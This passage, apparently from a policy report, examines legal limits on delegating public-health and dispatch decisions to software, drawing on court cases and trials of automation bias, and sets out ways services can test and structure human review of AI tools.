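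The laws also differ on who may restrict a whole population. In England the Secretary of State does so by regulation. In Victoria in 2020, an officer who was not accountable to Parliament and perhaps not even senior could confine everyone in the state to their homes. The Supreme Court of Victoria noted this with some unease.

An announcement by a more senior person does not replace an order from the official with the legal power to make it. New Zealand's Prime Minister told people to stay at home from 25 March 2020, but the Director-General of Health, who held that power, did not issue the order until 3 April. The country's High Court declared that the government had unlawfully limited people's rights for those nine days.

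### Who decided on Melbourne's curfew

Victoria imposed a night curfew on greater Melbourne in August 2020, during a second wave of COVID-19. On 13 September, Michelle Giles, an infectious diseases physician in the state health department, signed directions that continued the curfew but moved its start from 8 pm to 9 pm. Michelle Loielo, whose restaurant had lost most of its income, sued the next day. She argued first that Giles had acted under dictation from the Premier, Daniel Andrews.

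The circumstances made this plausible. Giles had joined the department six weeks earlier and had never made such directions. The Chief Health Officer, Brett Sutton, gave her the power on the Friday to fill in for a colleague on leave. Andrews had already published a plan that included the 9 pm curfew, and had told reporters that the curfew was his decision and that it made the rules easier for police to enforce. On the Sunday morning he announced that it would continue. Other staff drafted the directions, and Giles knew that if she refused to sign, they would take the matter to the head of the department. That evening the Premier's office asked for changes, and she signed the revised version.

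Justice Ginnane nevertheless found that Giles had made the decision herself. He relied on her testimony and on what she had done that weekend:

- She had followed daily outbreak data since August, and she discussed the directions with Sutton in two phone calls.
- At 1.50 pm, before the drafts reached her, she emailed colleagues that cases had fallen while a curfew was in place, and that removing it could expose the community to "an unmeasured risk".
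- She read legal advice warning that the curfew might be incompatible with human rights.
- She spent from 5.30 pm until just after 11 pm going through eleven sets of directions, with a box to tick for "agreed" or "not agreed" on each.
- When the Premier's office wanted changes, she asked what the problem was before signing again. The changes did not concern the curfew.

The judge treated dictation as a question of fact. An official acts under dictation if she gives "no real independent attention" to the discretion, and he was satisfied that Giles had given it her attention. He saw nothing unusual in other people drafting the documents. He conceded that the prospect of staff going over her head might have left such a new officer little choice, but he believed she had taken the task seriously. He also pointed out that Andrews had announced several other changes that morning, and Loielo did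 not claim Giles had signed those under orders.

The email is probably better evidence than the testimony, because Giles wrote it before anyone had sued. It is still imperfect, because the colleague who began the exchange was documenting the curfew's health justification for a legal review, and Andrews had already made his announcement. Giles was also the only witness, so a judge who found her less credible could have reached the opposite conclusion from much the same documents.

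Loielo's other arguments failed too. Giles accepted that no evidence isolated the curfew's effect from that of the other restrictions, but the court held that she could reasonably keep it as part of a package that seemed to be working. It also found the limits on human rights proportionate.

### The opposite result in Alberta

Alberta's chief medical officer of health, Deena Hinshaw, also signed orders that matched what politicians wanted. The statute let the medical officer take whatever steps she "considers necessary", but Hinshaw testified that she made recommendations, elected officials decided, and her orders gave their decisions legal force. In *Ingram v Alberta (Chief Medical Officer of Health)* (2023), Justice Romaine of the Court of King's Bench of Alberta held that the orders were invalid because the provincial cabinet had made the final decisions.

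The province argued that Hinshaw had kept "decisive involvement". She stood by her recommendations and had not signed any order stricter than she judged necessary. The judge thought this was not enough, because Hinshaw could refuse orders she considered too strict, but cabinet chose among the remaining options.

Hardcastle (2023), in *The Next Chapter in the Role of Alberta's Chief Medical Officer*, reports that because of the ruling, courts dismissed or prosecutors dropped charges against people who had broken the orders, including a pastor who had spent 35 days in jail. Hardcastle adds that the government could have avoided this by leaving the decisions to Hinshaw or amending the Act.

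### Adopting a model's recommendation

No court appears to have applied either case to software, so the following is an inference. Suppose a model links nine infections to a food-processing plant and drafts an order closing it for ten days. On the reasoning in *Loielo*, a health officer could sign the draft unchanged, even if her director had already told the press that the plant would close. But she would need her own reason for thinking the closure necessary, based on evidence beyond the recommendation, such as interviews with the nine patients or an inspection of the plant's ventilation.

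Giles could meet this standard because she knew the subject. The Premier had stressed enforcement, but she reached the same result by relying on the spread of the disease. An officer who had seen only the model's output could hardly do the same, even if she sincerely agreed with it.

*Ingram* suggests two ways to fail. A department could write in its manual that the system determines who must isolate and the officer issues the order, which would be as damaging as Hinshaw's testimony. Or an officer could reject only recommendations that seemed too harsh and sign the rest, which would put her roughly in Hinshaw's position, with a veto in only one direction.

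A government could object that a model, unlike a cabinet, has no political aims and cannot overrule a medical officer. This objection is good when the model's output is an estimate, such as the probability that a patient is infectious, but weaker when it is a proposed order. The same is true of Coglianese and Lehr's comparison to a thermometer.

The time an officer takes would also be evidence. Giles spent about five and a half hours on eleven directions, or 30 minutes each, after two days of reading. At that pace, the Ontario officer would need 20 hours for her forty isolation orders. A court would probably accept much less time for short orders on similar facts, but signing all forty in ten minutes would mean an average of 15 seconds per person.

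### Forecasts for everyone and scores for one person

A model can forecast how many people will need hospital beds next month, which may lead a government to limit gatherings. It can also score individual people or businesses, and officials may use the scores to decide whom to isolate, whose contacts to trace or which businesses to inspect. A model that forecasts hospital demand well can still be poor at scoring individual cases.

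Suppose 10,000 people have been exposed to a disease and 100 of them are infected. A model could predict that total exactly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If its individual scores flag 90 of the infected people and 5% of the other 9,900, it flags 585 people, of whom 495 (85%) are not infected. Isolating all of them might still be justified for a very dangerous disease, but an official who doesn't know the 85% figure can't properly judge whether isolation is necessary for the person named on the order.

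This is one reason for stricter duties when software singles people out. Another is that a curfew affects voters, journalists and judges, who can all argue about it, while a person isolated by mistake may be the only one who knows of the mistake. The statutes partly reflect this difference. Under Victoria's emergency powers, an officer who detained someone had to explain why, beforehand if practicable, and an officer had to review at least every 24 hours whether the detention was still necessary. Neither duty applied to restrictions on the movement of about five million people. A minister suspended these provisions during the pandemic and replaced at least most of them with directives. Similarly, Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision about an individual but not a forecast for a city.

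A bad forecast can still do more harm in total, because it can close every school in a region. Political accountability is probably a better safeguard against that than a medical officer's signature. Victoria and Alberta have both moved in that direction. Once Victoria's Premier has declared a pandemic, the health minister may make any order the minister believes is reasonably necessary (Victorian Minister for Health, 2022). The Victorian Department of Health's *Pandemic Order Register* publishes the Chief Health Officer's advice and the minister's reasons within seven days of an order taking effect. If a forecast influenced the order, the public should be able to find it in those documents.

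Under a December 2023 change to Alberta law, cabinet may make the final decision on orders for everyone or for groups during a declared public health emergency, according to the Government of Alberta's *Providing clarity on public health order decisions*. Medical officers keep the final decision on orders about a specific person or public place. In such an emergency, an AI forecast would therefore mostly inform cabinet, while a score for one person would go to a medical officer.

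### How health agencies have used such tools

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published forecasts of flu hospital admissions that combine the work of many modelling teams. State and local officials, who hold most of the powers to restrict people, decide how to respond to the forecasts. The CDC has also used TowerScout, which searches aerial images for cooling towers that might be spreading Legionnaires' disease. Investigators still have to test the water in the towers it finds.

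In 2014, Chicago's health department tested a model that ranked food businesses by their risk of a critical violation. The city calculated that inspectors following the ranking would have found such violations about a week earlier on average. The ranking affected only the order of visits, and an inspector still had to find a violation. This makes it safer than a score used to decide who must isolate, although low-ranked businesses may go uninspected for longer.

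England's COVID-19 contact-tracing app came closer to automated decision-making. It estimated each user's risk from the distance and length of their contact with an infected person, and told those above a threshold to isolate. But the regulations that made self-isolation a legal duty in September 2020 expressly excluded notifications from the app, so users did not have to obey them as they would an instruction from a contact tracer. The reason was at least partly practical, because the app protected users' anonymity and its instructions would have been hard to enforce.

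The advice still had a large effect. The app sent more than 600,000 alerts in one week of July 2021, and many employers complained of staff shortages. For infected people without symptoms, the government then shortened the period over which the app looked for contacts from five days to two. Officials thus changed who was told to stay at home without considering any individual case.

### Screening invitations under the EU AI Act

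Health agencies also use AI to offer people care. Point 5(a) of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. One example in the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines is a system that suggests personalised invitations to preventive screening, such as mammograms, which is high-risk if it also evaluates whether each person is eligible. Under the same guidelines, a system that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access.

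That condition may be hard to keep. Suppose a health agency's software identifies 3,000 people who should have a diabetes check. If the agency invites them all, the software is outside point 5(a). If the agency has only 500 appointments and gives them to the people with the highest scores, the software affects who gets care and when, so it would probably be high-risk. Because a shortage of appointments can change the legal position of the same model, an agency should ask the provider before it runs short whether the system's intended purpose includes ranking people.

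The Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly cover a score that a health authority uses to decide which residents to isolate. Point 5(a) does not seem to apply, because isolation is not a benefit or service, and another entry covers health risks posed only by people entering the EU. Such a score might still be high-risk as a medical device. If it is not, the Act would regulate software that invites women to mammograms more strictly than software that recommends confining them to their homes. The Commission can add uses to the list. Until it adds this one, a resident's main protections are data protection law and any national statute that requires an official or a judge to find the isolation necessary.

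## Measuring whether human review catches errors

Most of the rules covered so far rely on a person who can disagree with the software. Researchers have tested whether dispatchers, nurses and doctors do so at the right moments.

### Alerts and priorities in dispatch centres

An early randomised trial on live emergency calls ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Software analysed the calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and when it detected them, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, analysed 654 calls in which the patient was in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The alert came about 20 seconds before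 dispatchers recognised the arrest, but they were no faster with it than without it.

The trial included only calls that triggered the software, so the software had detected all 654 arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alert still missed 22 arrests. About 82% of the alerts were false, so these misses don't show that dispatchers should always have followed the alerts. Following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. The trial also had little room to find a benefit, because unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of arrests. This made the ten-point improvement its designers had planned for impossible.

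A later Swedish trial tested a tool very similar to the ambulance queue score discussed earlier. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance came free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of these, chosen at random, software marked the patient it rated at highest risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, on a standard early warning score.

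Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The 5.8-point gain with the tool is barely statistically significant, and the researchers concede that rerunning the random procedure that filled in missing vital signs could make the gain non-significant.

The dispatchers followed the tool 80.9% of the time. Had they always followed it, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time, so on average their overrides reduced accuracy. But the evidence from dispatch centres is limited. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found five studies of dispatch support, of which one was a randomised trial, probably the Swedish one.

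### Clinicians shown wrong advice

The Copenhagen analysis left out false alerts, so it could show whether dispatchers ignored good advice but not whether they followed bad advice. Experiments on clinicians usually test whether they follow bad advice by giving them advice the researchers know is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments in written cases based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians who saw it chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Those who saw the wrong prediction gave more unnecessary treatments and withheld more necessary ones.

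A smaller trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

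The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, an older study of mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

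Not every experiment finds this. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes one in which bad advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The problem also may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

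The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Labelling data is very different from answering emergency calls, but the result supports the concern that dispatchers will override fewer wrong prompts if they have to fill in a form each time.

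These experiments probably don't measure how often staff are misled in practice. Their AI was wrong far more often than a service would tolerate, which might have made participants wary of it. Participants also had plenty of time. The Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, whereas the FDA is most worried about automation bias when a clinician has only seconds to decide.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

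If people often accept wrong advice and reject right advice, a service needs to know whether adding a person to the software improves the result. The best-known recent comparison in emergency diagnosis is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*. It tested OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians on the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing their source. The model did best, and its lead was largest at triage, when there was least information. In the published version, the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The gap has probably widened, since o1 dates from 2024.

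The Boston study did not test doctors using the model on these patients. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) came closer to routine work by comparing a Budapest hospital before and after its radiologists gained optional access to fracture-detection software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*).

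| Study and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues: correct or very close diagnosis at triage | 54% and 48% (two physicians) | 66% | Not tested |
| Gurabi and colleagues: fractures found | 89% | 88% in the first period, 93.5% in the second | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues: average score on written cases | 75% | 87% | 85% if the AI answered first, 82% if the doctor did |
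| Spangler and colleagues: ambulance sent to the sickest patient | 62.5% | 72.2% (estimated) | 68.3% |

In the three studies that tested people working with AI, they did at least slightly better than people alone, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of them. Some of the differences could be due to chance, including the radiologists' one-point gain and the gap between the AI and the doctors using it in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Earlier results were less encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher.

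The Budapest figures suggest how much radiologists and software could achieve together. In the second period, the software found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the software missed. The totals imply that no fracture escaped both, though following up everything that either one flagged would have produced more false alarms. The hospital let each radiologist decide whether to use the software, and the study does not record who looked at its output. It therefore does not show whether a radiologist who missed one of the 57 rejected the software's finding or never opened it, which would be very different failures of review.

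### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green draws a much broader conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green argues that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because a government can answer any objection by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person may then take the blame for the tool's errors.

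Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would then have to publish the justification and obtain approval after public review. Seattle's fire department did neither before it introduced prompts on live calls.

The Swedish trial and the later diagnostic trials count against the strongest version of Green's first claim, since people using a tool generally did better than people without one. But a tool can raise the average while its users still miss most of its mistakes. Suppose unaided dispatchers are right on 80 calls in 100 and a tool is right on 95. If the dispatchers accept everything the tool suggests, they will get 15 more calls right without catching any of the tool's five errors. The policies in Green's survey assume that human review is a safeguard, and trials that compare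 average scores can't establish that.

The two Swedish dispatch centres collected evidence about oversight in a controlled trial that began in one region and included only low-priority patients. Their trial answers the objection to Green's remedy that an agency can't collect such evidence until it has started using the tool. The stronger objection is delay. If a tool does get ambulances to sicker patients sooner, some people will be worse off while the public review takes place.

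### Training, design and selective review

The evidence that training improves oversight is weak, although Green's critics can reply that oversight fails when services do it badly and that better training or design would fix it. The Pakistani doctors were misled after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 9 points for clinicians who had used decision support before and by 12 points for those who hadn't.

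According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on reliance, explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. For example, if a sepsis alert displays a five-hour-old blood result, a doctor can see at a glance that the result is old. A paragraph of fluent reasoning about why the patient has sepsis might be harder to check.

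Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, with planted errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But the Swedish tool also had a colour-coded signal for its own confidence, and dispatchers followed the tool about equally often whether its confidence was high (81.7%) or low (80.3%). The results differ possibly because the doctors' traffic light was a second opinion from other models. A service that relies on such a signal has to test whether the signal is right.

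Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong and leave those cases to the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in nearly ideal conditions, because they knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong prediction. Accuracy recovered only from 50% to 55%. Clinicians also failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. Some may have taken "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Withholding advice selectively changes which mistakes clinicians make, and in respiratory failure a missed treatment may be worse than an unnecessary one.

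### Why an agreement rate proves little

Often the only figure services have on human review is how often staff accept the software's suggestions. This rate does not show whether staff catch errors, as with the two dispatchers who shared a 98% acceptance rate. If a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and staff accept 950, they reject 50. Those 50 rejections may include all of the errors, none of them, or about 2.5 (50 × 0.05) if staff rejected suggestions at random.

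A very high agreement rate between staff and an AI tool can show that human review is failing. If 50 of the tool's 1,000 suggestions are wrong and staff accept 990, they caught at most 10 of the errors. A service can make this calculation only if it knows roughly how often the tool is wrong, and many services do not. A lower agreement rate means staff could have caught more errors, but it does not show that they did.

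### Planted errors, first judgements and outcomes

A service can directly measure how often dispatchers catch errors by planting some. It might take recorded calls, attach wrong suggestions to 30 of them, mix these with calls that have correct suggestions, and ask dispatchers to handle them all. Without the correct suggestions, a dispatcher who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

If dispatchers catch all 30 errors in a test, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is still about 10%. Dispatchers who miss a share *m* of errors have a (1 − *m*)³⁰ chance of catching all 30, and that chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 9.5%. If 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, dispatchers could be missing as many as five of those errors. A single miss among the 30 raises the bound to about 15%. To lower it to 5%, dispatchers would have to catch 59 errors out of 59, and for 1% they would need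 299 out of 299.

This calculation also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the tool's real ones. The test would make review look better than it is if the planted errors were obvious or if only the most careful dispatcher took it. Staff who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than they do on a normal night shift, but planting errors in live emergency calls could kill someone.

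Recording a person's judgement before they see the advice shows what the advice changed. Everett and colleagues did this with the doctors who answered before the AI. After these doctors saw its analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An agreement rate would not have shown either number. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first also tends to reduce over-reliance.

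However, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer did 8.9 points worse on the diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it first. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. When it received a doctor's answer along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A service that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the person's answer from the software until the software has given its own.

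A dispatcher with two minutes per call can't write down a first judgement every time, but could do so on a sample of calls. The service can instead hide the tool's advice on randomly chosen calls, as the Swedish trial did. Dispatchers in that trial chose the tool's preferred patient 54.0% of the time without seeing its advice and 80.9% of the time when they saw it. The advice therefore changed roughly a quarter of their choices, which nobody could have worked out from the 80.9% alone.

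Neither method shows whether patients did better. To find out, a service has to compare outcomes for overridden and accepted suggestions. This was feasible in Sweden because every patient in the trial was due an ambulance, so crews could usually measure the vital signs of both the patient who got the first ambulance and the one who waited. It is much harder when the suggestion is to send no ambulance, as with the extra transfers to Seattle's nurse line.

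### When the tool is more accurate than the reviewer

The Swedish results raise a problem for laws that rely on human review. Dispatchers overrode the tool in 19.1% of the 660 situations in which they saw its advice, or about 126 times. Always following it would have raised the share of correct choices by 3.9 percentage points, or about 26 situations. If exactly one of the two choices was right in each override, the dispatchers were right about 50 times and the tool about 76 times.

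So the dispatchers were right about 40% of the time when they disagreed with the tool. Random overrides would have been right only about 28% of the time, since the tool was wrong that often overall. The dispatchers seem to have used some judgement in disagreeing, but not enough to improve the result. These are rough estimates, because two patients could tie and some situations involved more than two. The researchers also had not planned the analysis of full compliance before the trial.

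A manager who saw these figures might tell dispatchers to stop overriding the tool. More of the sickest patients would probably get the first ambulance, but the dispatchers' involvement would become a formality. Under Article 22 of the GDPR or its British successor, the service would then be making solely automated decisions with health data, which it can rarely do lawfully. If the service leaves dispatchers free to override the tool, it can comply more easily but may send some ambulances to the wrong patient.

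The researchers also estimated that a compromise, in which the tool decides when its confidence is high and the dispatcher decides when it is low, would have been correct 71.8% of the time. That is almost as good as always following the tool. The compromise would improve the results, but the legal problem would remain because no person would decide the high-confidence cases.

A better argument for keeping the override is that dispatchers sometimes know relevant facts that the tool may not have. The trial was not designed to test this. Before asking for the tool's advice, dispatchers had to exclude situations in which they knew something that mattered more than clinical risk, for instance that a patient was outdoors and might develop hypothermia, or that a nurse was already with the patient. The trial therefore left out many of the cases in which a person has most to add. On this evidence,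 a dispatcher who overrides the tool merely because they have a different impression of the same call notes is more likely to be wrong than the tool. Nobody appears to have tested whether dispatchers would do better if they overrode the tool only when they could name a relevant fact it may not have.

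## Setting up a tool so that the named official decides

Dispatchers probably add the most when they have information the software lacks. Whether they notice and act on that information depends partly on choices their service makes before they use the tool, such as what the screen displays, how many prompts appear in a shift and how much work it takes to disagree.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a cautious starting point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the tool is making the decisions and supervise it accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

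### The decision and the tool's role

Suppose an ambulance service wants to buy software that suggests which callers to transfer to a nurse. Before signing a contract, the service should write down what the decision is, who has the legal authority to make it, any limits on delegating it, and what the software may do. It might write that the dispatcher decides whether to transfer a caller, under a protocol the medical director approved, and that the software may suggest a transfer but may not transfer a caller or lower a priority code. Putting these terms in the contract makes it harder for the vendor to introduce automatic transfers in a later update.

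Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to describe the person's role precisely. They model the software as a program that can consult a human while it runs. A consultation is real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the program doesn't count. This gives three kinds of set-up:

- In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real consultations. The person can let it finish or stop it, but its output depends only on the data.
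- In endpoint action, the program does its work and then hands the person one real choice, which settles the result.
- In involved interaction, the program and the person go back and forth, with no fixed limit on the number of real consultations.

A dispatcher who can only click "accept" or "dismiss" is doing trivial monitoring. If she can choose between the nurse, an ambulance and further questions, that is endpoint action. If the software prompts her to check whether the father's speech is slurred, recalculates and perhaps prompts her for something else, that is involved interaction. A buyer can check whether the dispatcher's answers affect the result by asking the vendor what would change if she gave the opposite answer.

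Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action and, ideally, involved interaction, which gives people more chances to catch a problem early. Involved interaction suits a health officer with a day to decide better than a dispatcher with two minutes. Their categories describe the program, not the whole service, so "trivial" understates the role of a dispatcher who can dismiss the box and still send an ambulance herself.

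Adding human steps can also lead to loss of life or property. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. Under a French rule meant to avoid false callouts, fire alarms never notify the fire brigade automatically. An unsupervised employee on his third day phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

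The tool's role can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An ambulance service could let software raise a call's urgency on its own but require a person to make every downgrade. Many services already have a similar rule for dispatchers, who may use their own judgement only to raise urgency. The drawback is that an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable for someone else. If a statute gave the decision to a named official, letting software raise urgency on its own would also need a legal basis.

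### What the person sees, and when

The service can ask for any of three displays, shown here for the invented call about the dizzy father.

| Display | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The transcript, with "dizzy" and "vomited" highlighted | The dispatcher forms her own view | She may miss a pattern that the software found |
| Evidence for each option | For the nurse: he feels better lying down. For an ambulance: he is 61, and nobody has asked about his speech | She can see what is missing | It takes longer to read |
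| One recommendation | "Suggest nurse line" | It is the fastest | It is the easiest to accept without thinking |

In the second design, which researchers call evaluative AI, the software presents evidence for and against each possible outcome but recommends none of them (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). This design is probably best when the person deciding has a few minutes. For a suspected cardiac arrest, a single clear alert makes more sense.

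The form of an explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made participants more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passage had no clear effect. Tutoring is very different from emergency calls, but the result is a reason to try highlighting the caller's words before paying for a feature that gives written reasoning.

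Withholding advice can also influence people. It did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, even though the clinicians had first confirmed that they should make their own assessment when advice was withheld. Dispatchers could likewise take the absence of a prompt as a sign that a call is, or is not, serious. The service should tell dispatchers what the absence of a prompt means and then check how they interpret it in practice.

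The EDPS suggests that staff record their own judgement before seeing the output, if the task is not urgent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's took 688 seconds per case on average, against 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference could be due to chance, although it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. A health officer can easily spare a minute and should decide before seeing the output, but a dispatcher could work this way only on a sample of calls.

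When the person decides first and the software sees their answer, telling it to do its own analysis is not enough to keep its answer independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of AI models on 61 published hospital cases, giving them an expert's opinion and instructing them to conduct their own analysis. Seeing the opinion raised the share of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the opinion was misleading, the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for the best newer models. A doctor might reasonably take the AI's agreement as confirmation, even though it has partly repeated what she typed.

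### Running the tool unseen

Before anyone relies on the tool, the service can run it in "shadow mode". *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes this as running the software on live cases alongside normal work, without letting its outputs enter the record or affect any decision. This tests the tool on the service's real mix of cases, which may differ from the vendor's old data. In an NHS evaluation reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team at first hid a tool's outputs from radiologists and clinicians. It then used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare the safety case that the NHS standard DCB0160 requires.

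During the silent period, the ambulance service would record which callers the software would have sent to the nurse and then find out what happened to them. It should look separately at callers with strong accents, poor phone lines or an interpreter. This period is also the last chance to record how dispatchers decide without prompts, and a service that skips it will have nothing to compare later results with.

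Before testing software whose outputs are hidden from the dispatcher, the service needs to decide whether anyone should intervene if the software detects a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher has missed. Sealing the outputs until the call is over gives the cleanest test, but would leave the service with a record of a warning that nobody read. Having a clinician watch for the most serious outputs is safer, but it needs staff and makes the comparison less clean. The second option is easier to defend for a tool that looks for life-threatening emergencies.

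A service should set the length and pass mark of its shadow-mode trial before seeing the results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, notes a lack of formal guidance on such silent trials, so the service will have to choose both itself. Shadow mode tests the software but not the people who will use it. The next step is to test those people by planting errors in recorded calls and then showing prompts on randomly chosen live calls.

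### Thresholds as decisions

Suppose the software scored each of 6,000 calls in the silent period from 0 to 100 on how suitable it was for the nurse line. With a threshold of 90, it would have suggested transferring 400 callers, 4 of whom urgently needed an ambulance. With a threshold of 80, it would have suggested transferring 900 callers, 18 of whom urgently needed an ambulance.

The risk among the 500 additional callers is 2.8% (14 ÷ 500), which is higher than the apparent rise from 1% to 2% suggests. Whoever chooses 80 accepts in advance that, for every 6,000 calls, the software will steer 14 more callers in real danger towards a nurse, though dispatchers will catch some of them. In return, up to 486 others may not tie up an ambulance. The choice may still be right, but it is a medical and political judgement that settles many cases before anyone phones, so it shouldn't be a default that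 the vendor picked.

The person who approves the threshold should have the legal authority to approve the same rule as a written policy. For the nurse line, that is probably the medical director. For isolation orders, it would be the health officer, who must also allow exceptions. The record should include the thresholds considered, the errors expected at each, the reason for the choice, the approver's name and a review date.

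A new version of the software needs fresh approval even if the threshold stays at 80, because a score of 80 may no longer mean the same thing. On busy nights, a manager with no free ambulances will be tempted to lower the threshold, so the medical director could approve a second setting in advance and specify when it applies.

### Does a signature add control?

New York enacted a rule that would have required named people to sign for such choices. *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* (Public.Law) required an agency to complete an impact assessment "bearing the signature of one or more individuals responsible for meaningful human review". The agency had to repeat the assessment every two years, and before any material change that might alter the tool's outcomes. *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 504* (Public.Law) also required the agency to send the assessment to the governor and legislative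 leaders at least 30 days before using the tool, and to publish it, with some exceptions.

The New York State Senate's *Section 403 Impact assessments*, an earlier version for state agencies, had the same signature rule. Legislators repealed both versions before they took effect, so New York offers a model but no evidence of how well the rule works.

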